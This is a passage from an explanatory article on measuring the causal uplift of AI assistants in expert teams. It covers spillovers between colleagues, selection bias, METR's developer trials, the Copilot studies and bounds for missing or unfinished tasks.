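# Measuring the causal uplift of AI assistance inside expert teams

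## What does uplift mean when experts work in teams?

Uplift is the change in human performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative. If an engineer closes ten tickets a month with a coding assistant and would have closed eight without it, the uplift is two tickets a month. Uplift can also be zero or negative. Employers measure it to decide whether an assistant is worth its price. AI companies and governments measure it to judge how much a model would help someone carry out an attack, for instance with a biological weapon.

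The randomized trial, the standard tool for measuring uplift, came to AI from fields such as medicine, where a pill usually affects only the patient who takes it. Experts seldom work alone. A programmer's code goes to a reviewer, and a virologist's protocol goes to whoever runs the assay. So when people with an assistant outperform people without one, the assistant is only one possible explanation. Stronger people may have adopted it first, or its users may be in stronger teams or have had months to get good at using it. Economists who study how co-workers affect one another face much the same problem, and many of their methods apply here.

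### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Yᵢ(1) is what person i would produce in a given month with the assistant, and Yᵢ(0) is what the same person would produce in that month without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The uplift for person i is the difference, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe it, because the person works that month either with the assistant or without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The child takes one test at the end of the year, and the score under the other programme stays unknown.

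Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to measure a unit without the treatment today, assume that the untreated result would be the same tomorrow, then apply the treatment and measure again. This works well for laboratory equipment but is much shakier for an expert whose projects and colleagues change from month to month, and Holland stressed that no one can test the assumption. The second is to estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], instead of the effect on an individual. People with the assistant provide information about the first term, and people without it about the second.

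For that to work the two groups have to be comparable, and if people choose for themselves they usually aren't. With A = 1 for users and A = 0 for non-users, the gap in the raw data splits into two pieces:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1] + ( E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0] )

The first piece is the average uplift among users. The piece in brackets is selection, the difference that would exist between the two groups if neither had the assistant. Random assignment removes selection on average, because a coin flip doesn't depend on talent. A single trial can still split talent unevenly by chance, and its margin of error has to allow for that.

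Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. In uplift studies, the other cause is the baseline, which is what people in the comparison group may use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies and found that baselines varied widely. Some comparison groups had only basic internet search, while others had human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was released. An uplift figure is close to meaningless without its baseline, and a figure measured against search engines can't be substituted for one measured against last year's AI tools.

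Organizations don't agree on the word either. Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) used "human uplift evaluations" for studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several such usages. The research organization RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from AI access. Anthropic uses it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without a methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses it, and has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve human performance. The guidelines recommend the neutral "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes improvement. Paskov and colleagues agree that the term is a misnomer but keep it because the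 field has settled on it.

### How shared work breaks the definition

The notation Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) gives each person exactly two potential outcomes. This makes sense only under the no-interference assumption, which is that a person's output depends on their own access to the assistant and on nobody else's. Vaccines are a standard example of where this assumption fails, because an unvaccinated person's risk of infection depends on how many neighbours have had the shot. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that vaccine researchers often assume partial interference instead, in which people affect others inside their own group but not in other groups.

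Expert teams break the assumption because one member's use of the assistant can either help or burden colleagues. In an example from the *Principles and Guidelines*, an employee with the assistant may pass AI-generated templates to colleagues who lack it. The colleagues improve, which narrows the measured gap and makes the assistant look weaker because its benefits have spread. By contrast, one respondent in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, complained that colleagues save time by generating code and documents while "other coworkers have to spend disproportionately more time to review and correct" them.

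In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) tracked contributors to Microsoft-owned open-source projects before and after the June 2021 preview of Copilot, comparing programming languages that Copilot officially supported with those it did not. Among peripheral contributors, those with the least earlier work increased their commits (saved changes to the code) by 43.5%. The core developers, who do most of the checking, reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own commits fell by 19%.

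This was not an experiment, and the core developers could use Copilot too, so the 19% mixes the effect of their own access with the effect of everyone else's. Still, if newcomers' extra code gave the core developers more to review, one would expect them to review more and write less, as they did. A study of only the newcomers would have reported a large gain and missed this change in the core developers' work.

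When colleagues' access to an AI assistant can affect a person's output, that output depends on exactly who has the assistant. Each person in a team of five then has 2⁵ = 32 potential outcomes instead of two, and no realistic study could estimate them all. Two simplifying assumptions make the problem manageable. The first, partial interference, is that people are affected only by access within their own team. The second is that only the share of teammates with access matters, not which teammates have it. A person's output then becomes Yᵢ(a, s), where a is 1 if the person has access and 0 if not, and s is the share of teammates who have it. (Researchers use "saturation" for the share of the whole team with access.) The second assumption loses real information, because equipping a team's only reviewer surely differs from equipping its newest hire, yet s can be the same in both cases.

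### Direct, spillover and whole-team effects

With that notation, the definitions are short. Each is an average over people.

| Effect | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | D(s) = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) | What a person's own access changes while colleagues' access stays at s |
| Spillover | S(a) = Y(a, 1) − Y(a, 0) | What changes for a person when all colleagues have access instead of none, while the person's own access stays at a |
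| Whole-team | W = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | What changes, per person, when everyone has access instead of no one |

The whole-team effect, W, is the sum of a direct effect and a spillover effect. Giving one person the assistant while no colleague has it adds D(0), and then giving it to all the colleagues adds S(1), so W = D(0) + S(1). Equipping the colleagues first gives the same total, W = S(0) + D(1). Without interference, the spillover effect is zero and all of W is direct, as *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) notes for its own version of these quantities. Terminology varies between fields. For example, *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) avoids the phrase "direct effect" here because it already has another meaning in work on causal diagrams.

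A freelancer or employee deciding whether to buy a single licence needs D(s), where s is the share of colleagues who already have the assistant. An employer deciding whether to buy one must also consider the effect on colleagues, since even one extra licence may reduce or add to their work.

A department deciding whether to equip all its staff needs to know W. W can be negative even when the direct effect is positive, because negative spillovers can outweigh it. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) recommends looking at S(0), the spillover onto people who don't have the treatment themselves, to see whether a programme is at risk of this. Many departments are no longer choosing between everyone and no one, and need the effect of somewhat wider access instead. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) shows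 that, when each person's treatment is decided by an independent coin flip, the effect of a small increase in access is the sum of the average direct and indirect effects.

It is harder to choose a formula for judging a threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets its thresholds at capabilities that enable "meaningful increases in risk of severe harm", so the relevant comparison is between what attackers could do with the model and with the tools they already have. A lone attacker has no teammates, so only the direct effect applies. For a small group that shares access, the right quantity is W. In either case, an average over ordinary participants may be a poor guide because, as Paskov and colleagues note, such decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour.

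### A worked example

Take an invented research department in which each person's monthly output, in points, follows a simple rule:

output = own ability + 1.0 if the person has AI + 1.0 × share of teammates with AI + 0.5 × mean teammate ability + 0.1 × months of practice with AI

The people who use the assistant have 2 points more ability than the people who don't. 75% of the users' teammates have AI, compared with 25% of the non-users' teammates, and the users' teammates are on average 1 point stronger. The users have had six months of practice. The gap in monthly output between users and non-users breaks down as follows.

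| Difference between users and non-users | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Own ability, 2 points higher | 2.0 |
| Own access to AI | 1.0 |
| Teammates' access, 75% against 25% | 0.5 |
| Teammates' ability, 1 point higher | 0.5 |
| Six months of practice | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **4.6** |

Of the 4.6 points a manager would see on a dashboard, 2.5 come from the ability of the users and their teammates and would be there without the assistant. The manager might well credit the assistant with all 4.6.

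Subtracting them leaves 2.1 points per person, which isn't the right estimate for any of the decisions above. It includes only half of the possible spillover, because it compares people with 75% and 25% of their teammates equipped, while equipping the department means going from none to all. The direct effect is 1.0 on day one and 1.6 after six months' practice. Adding the full spillover of 1.0 gives a whole-team effect of 2.6 points per person after six months. The dashboard overstates this effect by 2.0 points, and an analyst who corrects fully for ability but for nothing else understates it by 0.5.

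Now suppose the department runs a trial and flips a coin for each person to decide who gets AI. On average, the two groups then have the same ability, equally able teammates, and the same share of teammates with AI, about 50%. The trial therefore measures the direct effect, 1.0 on day one, but not the spillover, because both groups receive it equally.

A trial that varies AI access only within teams can miss harm to the team as a whole. If the spillover were −1.5 instead of +1.0, as might happen if AI-written drafts overload the reviewers, the trial would still show a gain of 1.0 on day one, but the true whole-team effect would be 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. Six months of practice would raise that effect to +0.1, leaving the department roughly where it began. To detect the harm, researchers would have to vary access between teams as well as within them.

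Real teams are also harder to analyse than this example. The rule behind these numbers simply adds the effects together, but an assistant may help a person more or less when their colleagues have one too, in which case D(0) and D(1) differ. We also know the term for teammates' ability only because the example stipulates it. In real data, strong people often have strong colleagues because of who hired or assigned them, even if neither made the other better. When a person and a group perform alike, it is also hard to tell whether the group's behaviour influences the person or merely reflects the behaviour of its members. Economists call this the reflection problem.

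### When practice and spillovers count as effects of AI

Both the spillover and the 0.6 points for practice are effects of the assistant, since neither would exist without it. Whether to count them depends on what the decision-maker can change. An employee choosing whether to open the assistant this morning can't change whether colleagues have theirs, but the head of the department is paying for those assistants too. Teammates' ability isn't an effect of AI in either case, unless the assistant changes who joins the team.

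The effect of practice can be divided in a similar way. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines an immediate effect, which compares a person who gets assistance for the first time with one who has never had it. It also defines a habituation effect, which compares a person who has had assistance all along with a first-time user. The sum of the two is the global effect. In the invented department, the immediate effect is 1.0, the habituation effect is 0.6 and the global effect is 1.6. In practice, the habituation effect can be negative, if people come to accept bad advice or to ignore good alerts. The paper also defines a skilling effect, which measures whether someone who loses the tool after long use does better or worse than someone who never had it.

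Most trials don't account for these effects. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 took account of how behaviour changes with repeated use. Their framework, though, assumes that one decision-maker's choices don't depend on whether another has assistance, which rules out spillovers between colleagues. An analysis of the department's 2.6 has to account for both repeated use and spillovers.

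A team that has a deadline on Friday and has never used the assistant should look at the uplift measured on day one. A firm signing a two-year contract should also count how much the assistant's benefit grows with practice, but not its staff's entire improvement, because people get better at their jobs over two years for reasons unrelated to AI.

For threats, the gap between the two figures may matter a great deal. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift at first but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use generative AI. Another complained that studies often fail to distinguish how well people use a model now from how well they would use it a few years after its release. Safety decisions usually depend on that later performance, which a trial lasting an afternoon doesn't measure.

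## Who chooses to use AI, and who drops out of the trials?

In the invented department, the users' own ability accounted for 2.0 of the 4.6 points between users and non-users. Something similar is likely in real workplaces. Able people may try new tools first, as at one software company where early adopters had higher output before they adopted. People with a lot to do also have more occasions to use the assistant. Either pattern makes the assistant look better than it is.

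Enthusiasm for AI inflates estimates from company records but deflates estimates from trials. A trial needs some people, or some tasks, to go without AI, and the people who value AI most are the least willing to accept that. If they stay away, the trial measures the benefit only among people who value it less.

### Heavy-use weeks may be busy weeks

One way to account for differences in ability is to compare each person with themselves over time. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. For each week, they counted each engineer's interactions with Copilot and the pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) that the engineer opened and later completed. Their model includes a separate starting level for each engineer, which removes the effects of anything about the person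 that stayed the same throughout, such as lasting differences in skill. It also includes a separate level for each calendar week, which removes the effects of holidays and company-wide deadlines.

This still leaves whatever changes for one person from week to week. An engineer with a large feature to ship may code for long hours, use Copilot constantly and complete a lot of pull requests, even if Copilot contributes nothing. So the model also holds constant the hours spent in code editors and web browsers:

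ln E[pull requests] = engineer level + week level + β₁ × coding hours + β₂ × browser hours + effect of Copilot use

Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks when they didn't use it, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of heavy use.

Because the 40.5% estimate holds hours constant, it doesn't count the time saved if Copilot lets an engineer finish the same work sooner. Heilman and colleagues therefore call it an efficiency effect, the extra output for a given amount of effort, and think it may understate the total benefit. But the estimate could also be too high, because an engineer might get easy, well-specified tickets that suit Copilot, or be more motivated that week, without working more hours. Reading the estimate as causal requires assuming that no such factors remain unaccounted for, which no test can confirm directly.

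They ran seven checks to see how plausible the assumption is. In one, they replaced Copilot use with use of Microsoft's AI features in Word, Excel, Teams and similar programs. This predicted almost nothing about pull requests, so a general burst of enthusiasm for AI probably doesn't explain the gain. Copilot use in the previous or following week didn't predict higher output either, which is evidence against the gain coming from productive spells that last several weeks. The gain was largest, at 70%, for pull requests touching seven or more files, whereas it should have been concentrated in small ones if engineers were merely splitting their work into smaller pieces.

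Another check was whether one engineer's Copilot use predicted how much their teammates produced that week, as it should if a release deadline were driving everyone's output. It hardly did, with differences of 1 to 2%. But this check works only if an engineer's Copilot use has no effect of its own on teammates' output. If a deadline raised everyone's output while one engineer's AI-written code gave the others more to review, the two effects could cancel and the check would detect neither.

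The comparison weeks may not be free of AI, either. Heilman and colleagues excluded engineers who never used Copilot, reasoning that they were probably using a different assistant. Copilot users could also have switched to another assistant in a "zero-use" week. The study is good evidence that the same person completes more in weeks of heavier Copilot use, even when working similar hours, but much weaker evidence of how far output would fall if Microsoft took Copilot away.

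### METR's first experiment

Heilman and colleagues considered that experiment infeasible because taking an established tool away from a random set of engineers would disrupt their work and lead many of them to use a substitute. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, avoided part of the problem by randomizing tasks instead of people.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on that task.

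Developers listed their tasks before a coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each one, so AI couldn't make them look more productive just by helping them split work into more pieces. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't allowed, they had to work without generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour.

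The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. This is one reason to be cautious about surveys such as METR's of May 2026, in which 349 technical workers reported a median 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work.

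The 19% includes an adjustment for bad luck in the coin flips. The tasks that ended up in the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the raw gap was 34%. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

ln(time) = α + β × AI allowed + δ × ln(forecast time without AI)

The forecasts came before the coin flips, so the assignment couldn't have influenced them. Adjusting for them therefore makes the estimate more precise without biasing it. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, which is 19% when β is about 0.17.

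The interval from 2% to 39% mostly reflects chance variation among these tasks. It doesn't account for how the result might differ with other developers, projects or ways of running the study. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* tries to allow for this by borrowing the typical spread between studies from collections of medical and economic trials. On that basis, the probability that AI slowed such developers down on average is between 66% and 79%, and a repeat trial could plausibly find anything from AI cutting the time tasks take by 55% to increasing it by 193%. That range is wide almost entirely because of the borrowed spread, which can't be estimated from a single trial. The first experiment soundly measured 16 people's work in early 2025, but it isn't enough to support a general conclusion.

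Becker and colleagues worried that developers who relied heavily on AI might have declined to join their study, although nobody gave that reason during recruitment. After the study, one participant said they probably wouldn't take part in another, because they didn't want to give up AI on half their work.

### The second experiment and the tasks it missed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer projects. By then, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision, were spreading among open-source developers. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks, and METR paid the developers $50 an hour.

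| | First experiment | Second, returning developers | Second, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

In the first row of results, AI slowed developers by 19% in early 2025 and sped up those who returned by 18% a few months later. This change may not mean that the tools improved, because six of the original developers are missing from the second figure and both of the later intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) said that AI probably did speed developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but they regarded their own data as only very weak evidence of how much.

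Their main concern was that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, and one who was torn about rejoining explained, "I really like using AI!" Those who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and in surveys 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The pay cut from $150 to $50 probably made both problems worse, since developers were paid less to do work they found unpleasant.

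Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers give up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they complete make working without AI look faster than it is, which understates AI's benefit.

Agents also made time hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Counting the whole wait makes the AI task look slower than it was. But if the other task is a no-AI one, the interruptions may lengthen it and make AI look better. This is another case of interference, but between one person's tasks instead of between colleagues.

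METR (2026) concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true benefit for these developers. Its argument is that developers refuse to take part, or withhold tasks, where they expect AI to help most, so the tasks left in the trial are the ones on which it helps least. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt their expectations, because developers there expected AI to help and it slowed them down. But developers can be far too optimistic about AI in general and still know which tasks suit it best.

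There is some evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This difference is consistent with METR's argument, but it is only suggestive, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, deliberately favouring a large difference, and gave no margins of error.

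### How much could the missing tasks matter?

Nobody timed the withheld tasks, but simple arithmetic shows what they could do to the average. If q is the share of work that developers withheld, then

true average saving = (1 − q) × saving on submitted tasks + q × saving on withheld tasks

Suppose AI saves 6% on submitted tasks, as TFD estimated, and 50% on the quarter of tasks withheld from the trial. The average saving across all tasks is then 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 50% = 17%, nearly three times the trial's estimate. Other assumptions would give very different averages.

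| Share of work withheld | AI saves 20% on it | AI saves 50% on it | AI saves 80% on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| 25% | 9.5% | 17% | 24.5% |
| 40% | 11.6% | 23.6% | 35.6% |

METR's survey doesn't show which row applies. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks they held back, which METR believes is a minority. The saving also depends on whether q counts tasks or hours. If a quarter of tasks are withheld and each would take three times as long by hand as the others, they make up half the working time, and the saving in hours is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 50% = 28%.

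TFD made a rough correction along these lines, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It also assumed that the missing ones resembled the high end of those in the data, where the developer with the largest estimated benefit saved 25%. This gave an overall saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and warned that no such method can truly correct for missing data. The estimate could still be too low, because it relies on the range of effects seen among submitted tasks. A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it has a saving of 90%, far outside that range.

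However, a 90% time saving can overstate the value that AI adds. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour. It would have taken 20 hours by hand, but she would never have built it that way, because it was worth only three hours of work to her. AI has therefore given her two hours of value, not 19. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) model how people divide their time among tasks and derive a general ordering. Uplift is smallest on the tasks people were doing before AI, larger when measured by the value of all their work, and largest on the tasks they take up once they have AI. They call cases like the dashboard, where the uplift on new tasks greatly exceeds the uplift in value, "Cadillac tasks".

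Some of METR's participants said agents had changed which tasks they attempted. If the withheld work includes many dashboards, 50% is a fair estimate of the time saved but overstates the value gained.

Usage logs contain the tasks a trial misses, but they are biased in the opposite direction because people bring AI the work it does well. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives an example in which Claude cuts the time for queries by 80%, and an analysis applies that saving to the broad occupational tasks the queries belong to. METR thinks the resulting estimate is probably too high, since the speedup on the questions people chose to ask may not extend to the rest of their job.

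### Bounds for unfinished tasks

If a developer withholds a task before it is randomly assigned, the comparison among the remaining tasks is still fair, but it covers a narrower set of work. Abandoning a task after assignment because AI isn't allowed biases the comparison, since the two groups no longer contain the same mix of tasks. However, the researchers know how many tasks were abandoned in each group, so they can calculate how wrong the result could be.

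A hypothetical trial assigns 100 tasks to be done with AI and 100 without. Developers finish 95 of the AI tasks, in 1.8 hours on average, and 80 of the no-AI tasks, in 2.0 hours on average. A comparison of only the finished tasks puts the time saved by AI at 0.2 hours per task.

Worst-case bounds replace the missing times with the most extreme values possible. If every task takes between zero and eight hours, the AI average lies between 1.71 and 2.11 hours, and the no-AI average between 1.60 and 3.20. The effect of AI could therefore be anywhere from saving 1.49 hours per task to adding 0.51. The advantage of these bounds is that they require no assumption about why people gave up, but with this many missing tasks they are too wide to show whether AI saves time.

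Trimming bounds, usually called Lee bounds after the economist David Lee, add the assumption that a developer who would finish a task without AI would also finish it with AI. The 95 tasks finished with AI then include about 80 that developers would have finished either way and about 15 that they finished only because they had AI. Nobody knows which 15, so the analyst tries both extremes. If removing the slowest 15 leaves an average of 1.2 hours, AI saves 0.8 hours. If removing the fastest 15 leaves an average of 2.1 hours, AI adds 0.1 hours.

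| Method | Change in hours per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Finished tasks only | −0.2 |
| Worst-case bounds | −1.49 to +0.51 |
| Lee bounds | −0.8 to +0.1 |

The Lee bounds are much narrower, but they apply only to tasks that people would finish in either condition. They also fail if AI sometimes stops people from finishing, for example when an agent damages the code so badly that the developer gives up. In this example, the true effect is probably nearer to a saving of 0.8 hours, because the tasks that people finish only with AI's help are likely to be slow.

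This problem was a minor threat to METR's first experiment. Developers failed to finish 6 AI tasks and 7 no-AI tasks, so Lee's method would trim only two or three of the 136 AI tasks. Developers also deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, mostly because the tasks had turned out too hard or no longer mattered, and Becker and colleagues found no sign that they dropped them because of the assignment to AI or no AI. Among developers who had no unfinished tasks other than those they deliberately dropped, the slowdown with AI was 21%.

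Becker and colleagues also ran a check much like a worst-case bound. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, they didn't know how long the developer would spend on changes after review. They assumed an hour for tasks in one group and zero for tasks in the other, then swapped the two. The estimated slowdown was 14% under one assumption and 23% under the other.

Such bounds matter more in the second experiment, because the no-AI condition itself discouraged some developers from finishing tasks. Bounds on unfinished tasks would still not account for work that developers never submitted, or for people who never joined. Accounting for those requires an assumption about how much is missing and how different it is, as in the calculation that gave 17%.

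### Randomizing tasks or people

METR's list of possible remedies includes randomizing developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either always with AI or never with it. Developers who already know their condition have no reason to withhold particular tasks from randomization, and those without AI can't leave an agent running on one task while doing another by hand. But joining such a study means risking weeks without AI, rather than going without it on about half of one's tasks. The keenest AI users would be even more likely to refuse, or to leave once they learned they had been assigned to work without it.

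Randomizing developers instead of tasks also takes many more people. When METR randomizes tasks, it can compare each developer's times with and without AI, so the differences in speed between developers, which would add noise if it randomized developers, largely cancel out. Suppose 16 developers do 15 tasks each, and lasting differences between developers account for 20% of the variation in completion times. Randomizing by developer would then take nearly five times as many developers for an equally precise estimate.

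Neither choice helps much if people refuse to work without AI. METR also proposed shorter, better-paid experiments, in which participants might accept working without it. Another proposal was to give everyone the same fixed task, so that participants couldn't withhold tasks. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, included no rerun of the developer trial.

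At the end of that month, though, METR published a pilot of the fixed-task approach, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It also removed the main reason to refuse by giving every participant AI, randomly assigning them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the baseline is an older AI model instead of no AI, this result is useful to someone deciding whether to upgrade but can't be compared with the 19% slowdown. It also comes from a single task that METR chose, not from work the participants would otherwise have been doing.

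## What does a trial measure when people ignore the assistant or already have one?

An employer can randomly assign AI licences, but it can't make people use them. Some people with a licence never use it, and some without one get the same assistant, or a similar one, elsewhere. Random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, but the difference between them measures the effect of offering a licence, which can be much smaller than the effect of using the assistant.

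### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

The offer effect is the average difference in results between everyone assigned a licence and everyone not assigned one, whatever they then did with it. Statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect. With Z = 1 for people assigned a licence and Z = 0 for the rest:

offer effect = E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]

Dropping the people who ignored their licences would bring back selection bias, because the remaining users chose to use the assistant. It is safer to keep everyone and divide the average effect of offering a licence by the difference in usage between the two groups. Suppose that 60 in every 100 workers with a licence use the assistant, and 10 in every 100 without a licence get hold of it anyway. The licence then changes whether 50 in every 100 workers use it. If the offer saves an average of one hour per worker, or 100 hours per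 100 workers, those 50 people must account for all of it, at an average of two hours each.

complier effect = offer effect ÷ (share using it with a licence − share using it without one)

The complier effect, also called the local average treatment effect, applies only to people whose use of the assistant changes because of their assignment. It doesn't cover the 10 who would have used the assistant regardless, or the 40 who ignored it. An employer that plans to buy licences and let staff choose whether to use them needs the offer effect. Neither effect is enough if the employer plans to make everyone use the assistant, because it would also need to know what the assistant would do for the 40.

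The division works only under certain conditions. Assignment must be random, and it must change use, preferably by a lot, because dividing by a small share magnifies the noise along with the effect. There must be nobody who would use the assistant only if refused a licence. Most importantly, assignment must affect results only through the kind of use that the researchers measured. A training day that comes with the licence could break this condition by improving people's habits on its own. Colleagues' licences could also break it if researchers assign licences to whole teams. The condition can also fail when researchers count only heavy use, because lighter use may affect results too.

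### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The tool was Microsoft 365 Copilot (not GitHub Copilot), which adds AI to programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word and can summarize email threads, draft replies and write up meetings. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, randomly assigned at least 50 of them among workers it had recruited, and agreed to keep that assignment for six months. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft. The data came from the programs' activity logs, which record how people spend their time but not the content or quality of their work.

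Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Being offered Copilot cut this by 1.29 hours, and using it in at least half of the weeks cut it by an estimated 3.56 hours, or 31%. Workers with Copilot answered about as many email threads as before. Their time in meetings hardly changed, although they used Copilot most in Teams. Dillon and colleagues take this to mean that people changed the habits they could change alone, while changing meeting habits would have required colleagues to agree.

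The 3.56 hours is the offer effect, 1.29 hours, divided by the rise in the share of regular users. A licence must therefore have raised that share by about 36 percentage points (1.29 ÷ 3.56 = 0.36). About 9% of workers with licences never opened Copilot. If the comparison group had almost no regular users, then roughly 55% of the workers with licences used Copilot, but in fewer than half of the weeks.

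The calculation assumes that Copilot saved no time for that 55%, so it attributes any time they did save to the regular users. If each of them saved half an hour a week, they account for 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.28 hours of the offer effect. That leaves 1.01 hours, and 1.01 ÷ 0.36 is about 2.8 hours per regular user, not 3.6. If everyone who ever opened Copilot saved the same amount, the saving would be 1.29 ÷ 0.91 = 1.4 hours per user.

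The estimated time saving depends on who counts as a user, as successive versions of the paper show. In the first version, Dillon and colleagues reported a saving of 3 hours for "workers who used the tool". The latest version, revised in 2026, covers the second half of the trial and counts 80% of the workers with licences as users. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, these users saved about 2 hours, or 17%.

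| Version | Offer effect, hours a week | Effect on users, hours a week | Implied rise in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | −1.4 | −3.0 | 47 points |
| May 2025 | −1.3 | −3.6 | 36 points |
| 2026 revision | −1.4 | −2.0 | 70 points |

The effect of offering Copilot barely changes, while the effect on users falls from 3.6 hours to 2.0. The newest figure is the easiest to defend because, with a broad definition of use, there are fewer people whose savings could be credited to someone else. Its implied rise in use of 70 percentage points is below the 80% who used Copilot, which would be expected if about a tenth of the comparison group had also obtained it. Some of that group did get licences, though rounding may explain part of the gap.

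The definition of email time matters at least as much. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same trial, estimated that people offered the tool spent 12 minutes less a week reading email, and regular users half an hour less. The larger figures count whole sessions in Outlook, including pauses of up to 15 minutes between emails. People with licences opened about seven fewer emails a week, perhaps because they read Copilot's summaries instead. Opening fewer emails can split one long session into several short ones, so recorded email time may fall by more than the time workers save.

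### What the split by colleagues' access can show

Dillon and colleagues also checked whether Copilot affected workers differently when their colleagues had it too. They used records of meetings, calls, chats, emails and shared documents to identify each worker's closest colleagues, seven on average. The median worker had one close colleague with a licence, or 11.9% of the group. They estimated the effects separately for workers above and below that median.

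The offer saved 1.43 hours of email a week in the group with more licensed colleagues and 1.16 hours in the other. When several people had worked on a document, workers with Copilot finished it 54 hours sooner in the first group and 18 hours sooner in the second. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant on these or any other outcomes.

Colleagues' access may still matter. Even in the "high" group, only 37% of colleagues had a licence on average, and Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that their design may be unable to detect team-level effects. The estimates are also imprecise. If we treat the two email figures as independent, having more licensed colleagues could have changed the saving by anywhere from a 0.4-hour reduction to a 0.9-hour increase.

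Both figures are direct effects, D(s) at a higher and a lower value of s, which is a deeper problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. A harm that falls equally on everyone in a team, such as an extra hour a week spent reading colleagues' Copilot-written emails, cancels out of both figures, as in the invented department.

To find that lost hour, researchers would have to compare people without licences in teams that have many licences with people without licences in teams that have few. But nobody randomized how many of a person's colleagues got licences, and teams with many licences may have differed from the others to begin with. Only a trial that randomizes the share of each team that gets licences can rule that out.

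### Three trials with software developers

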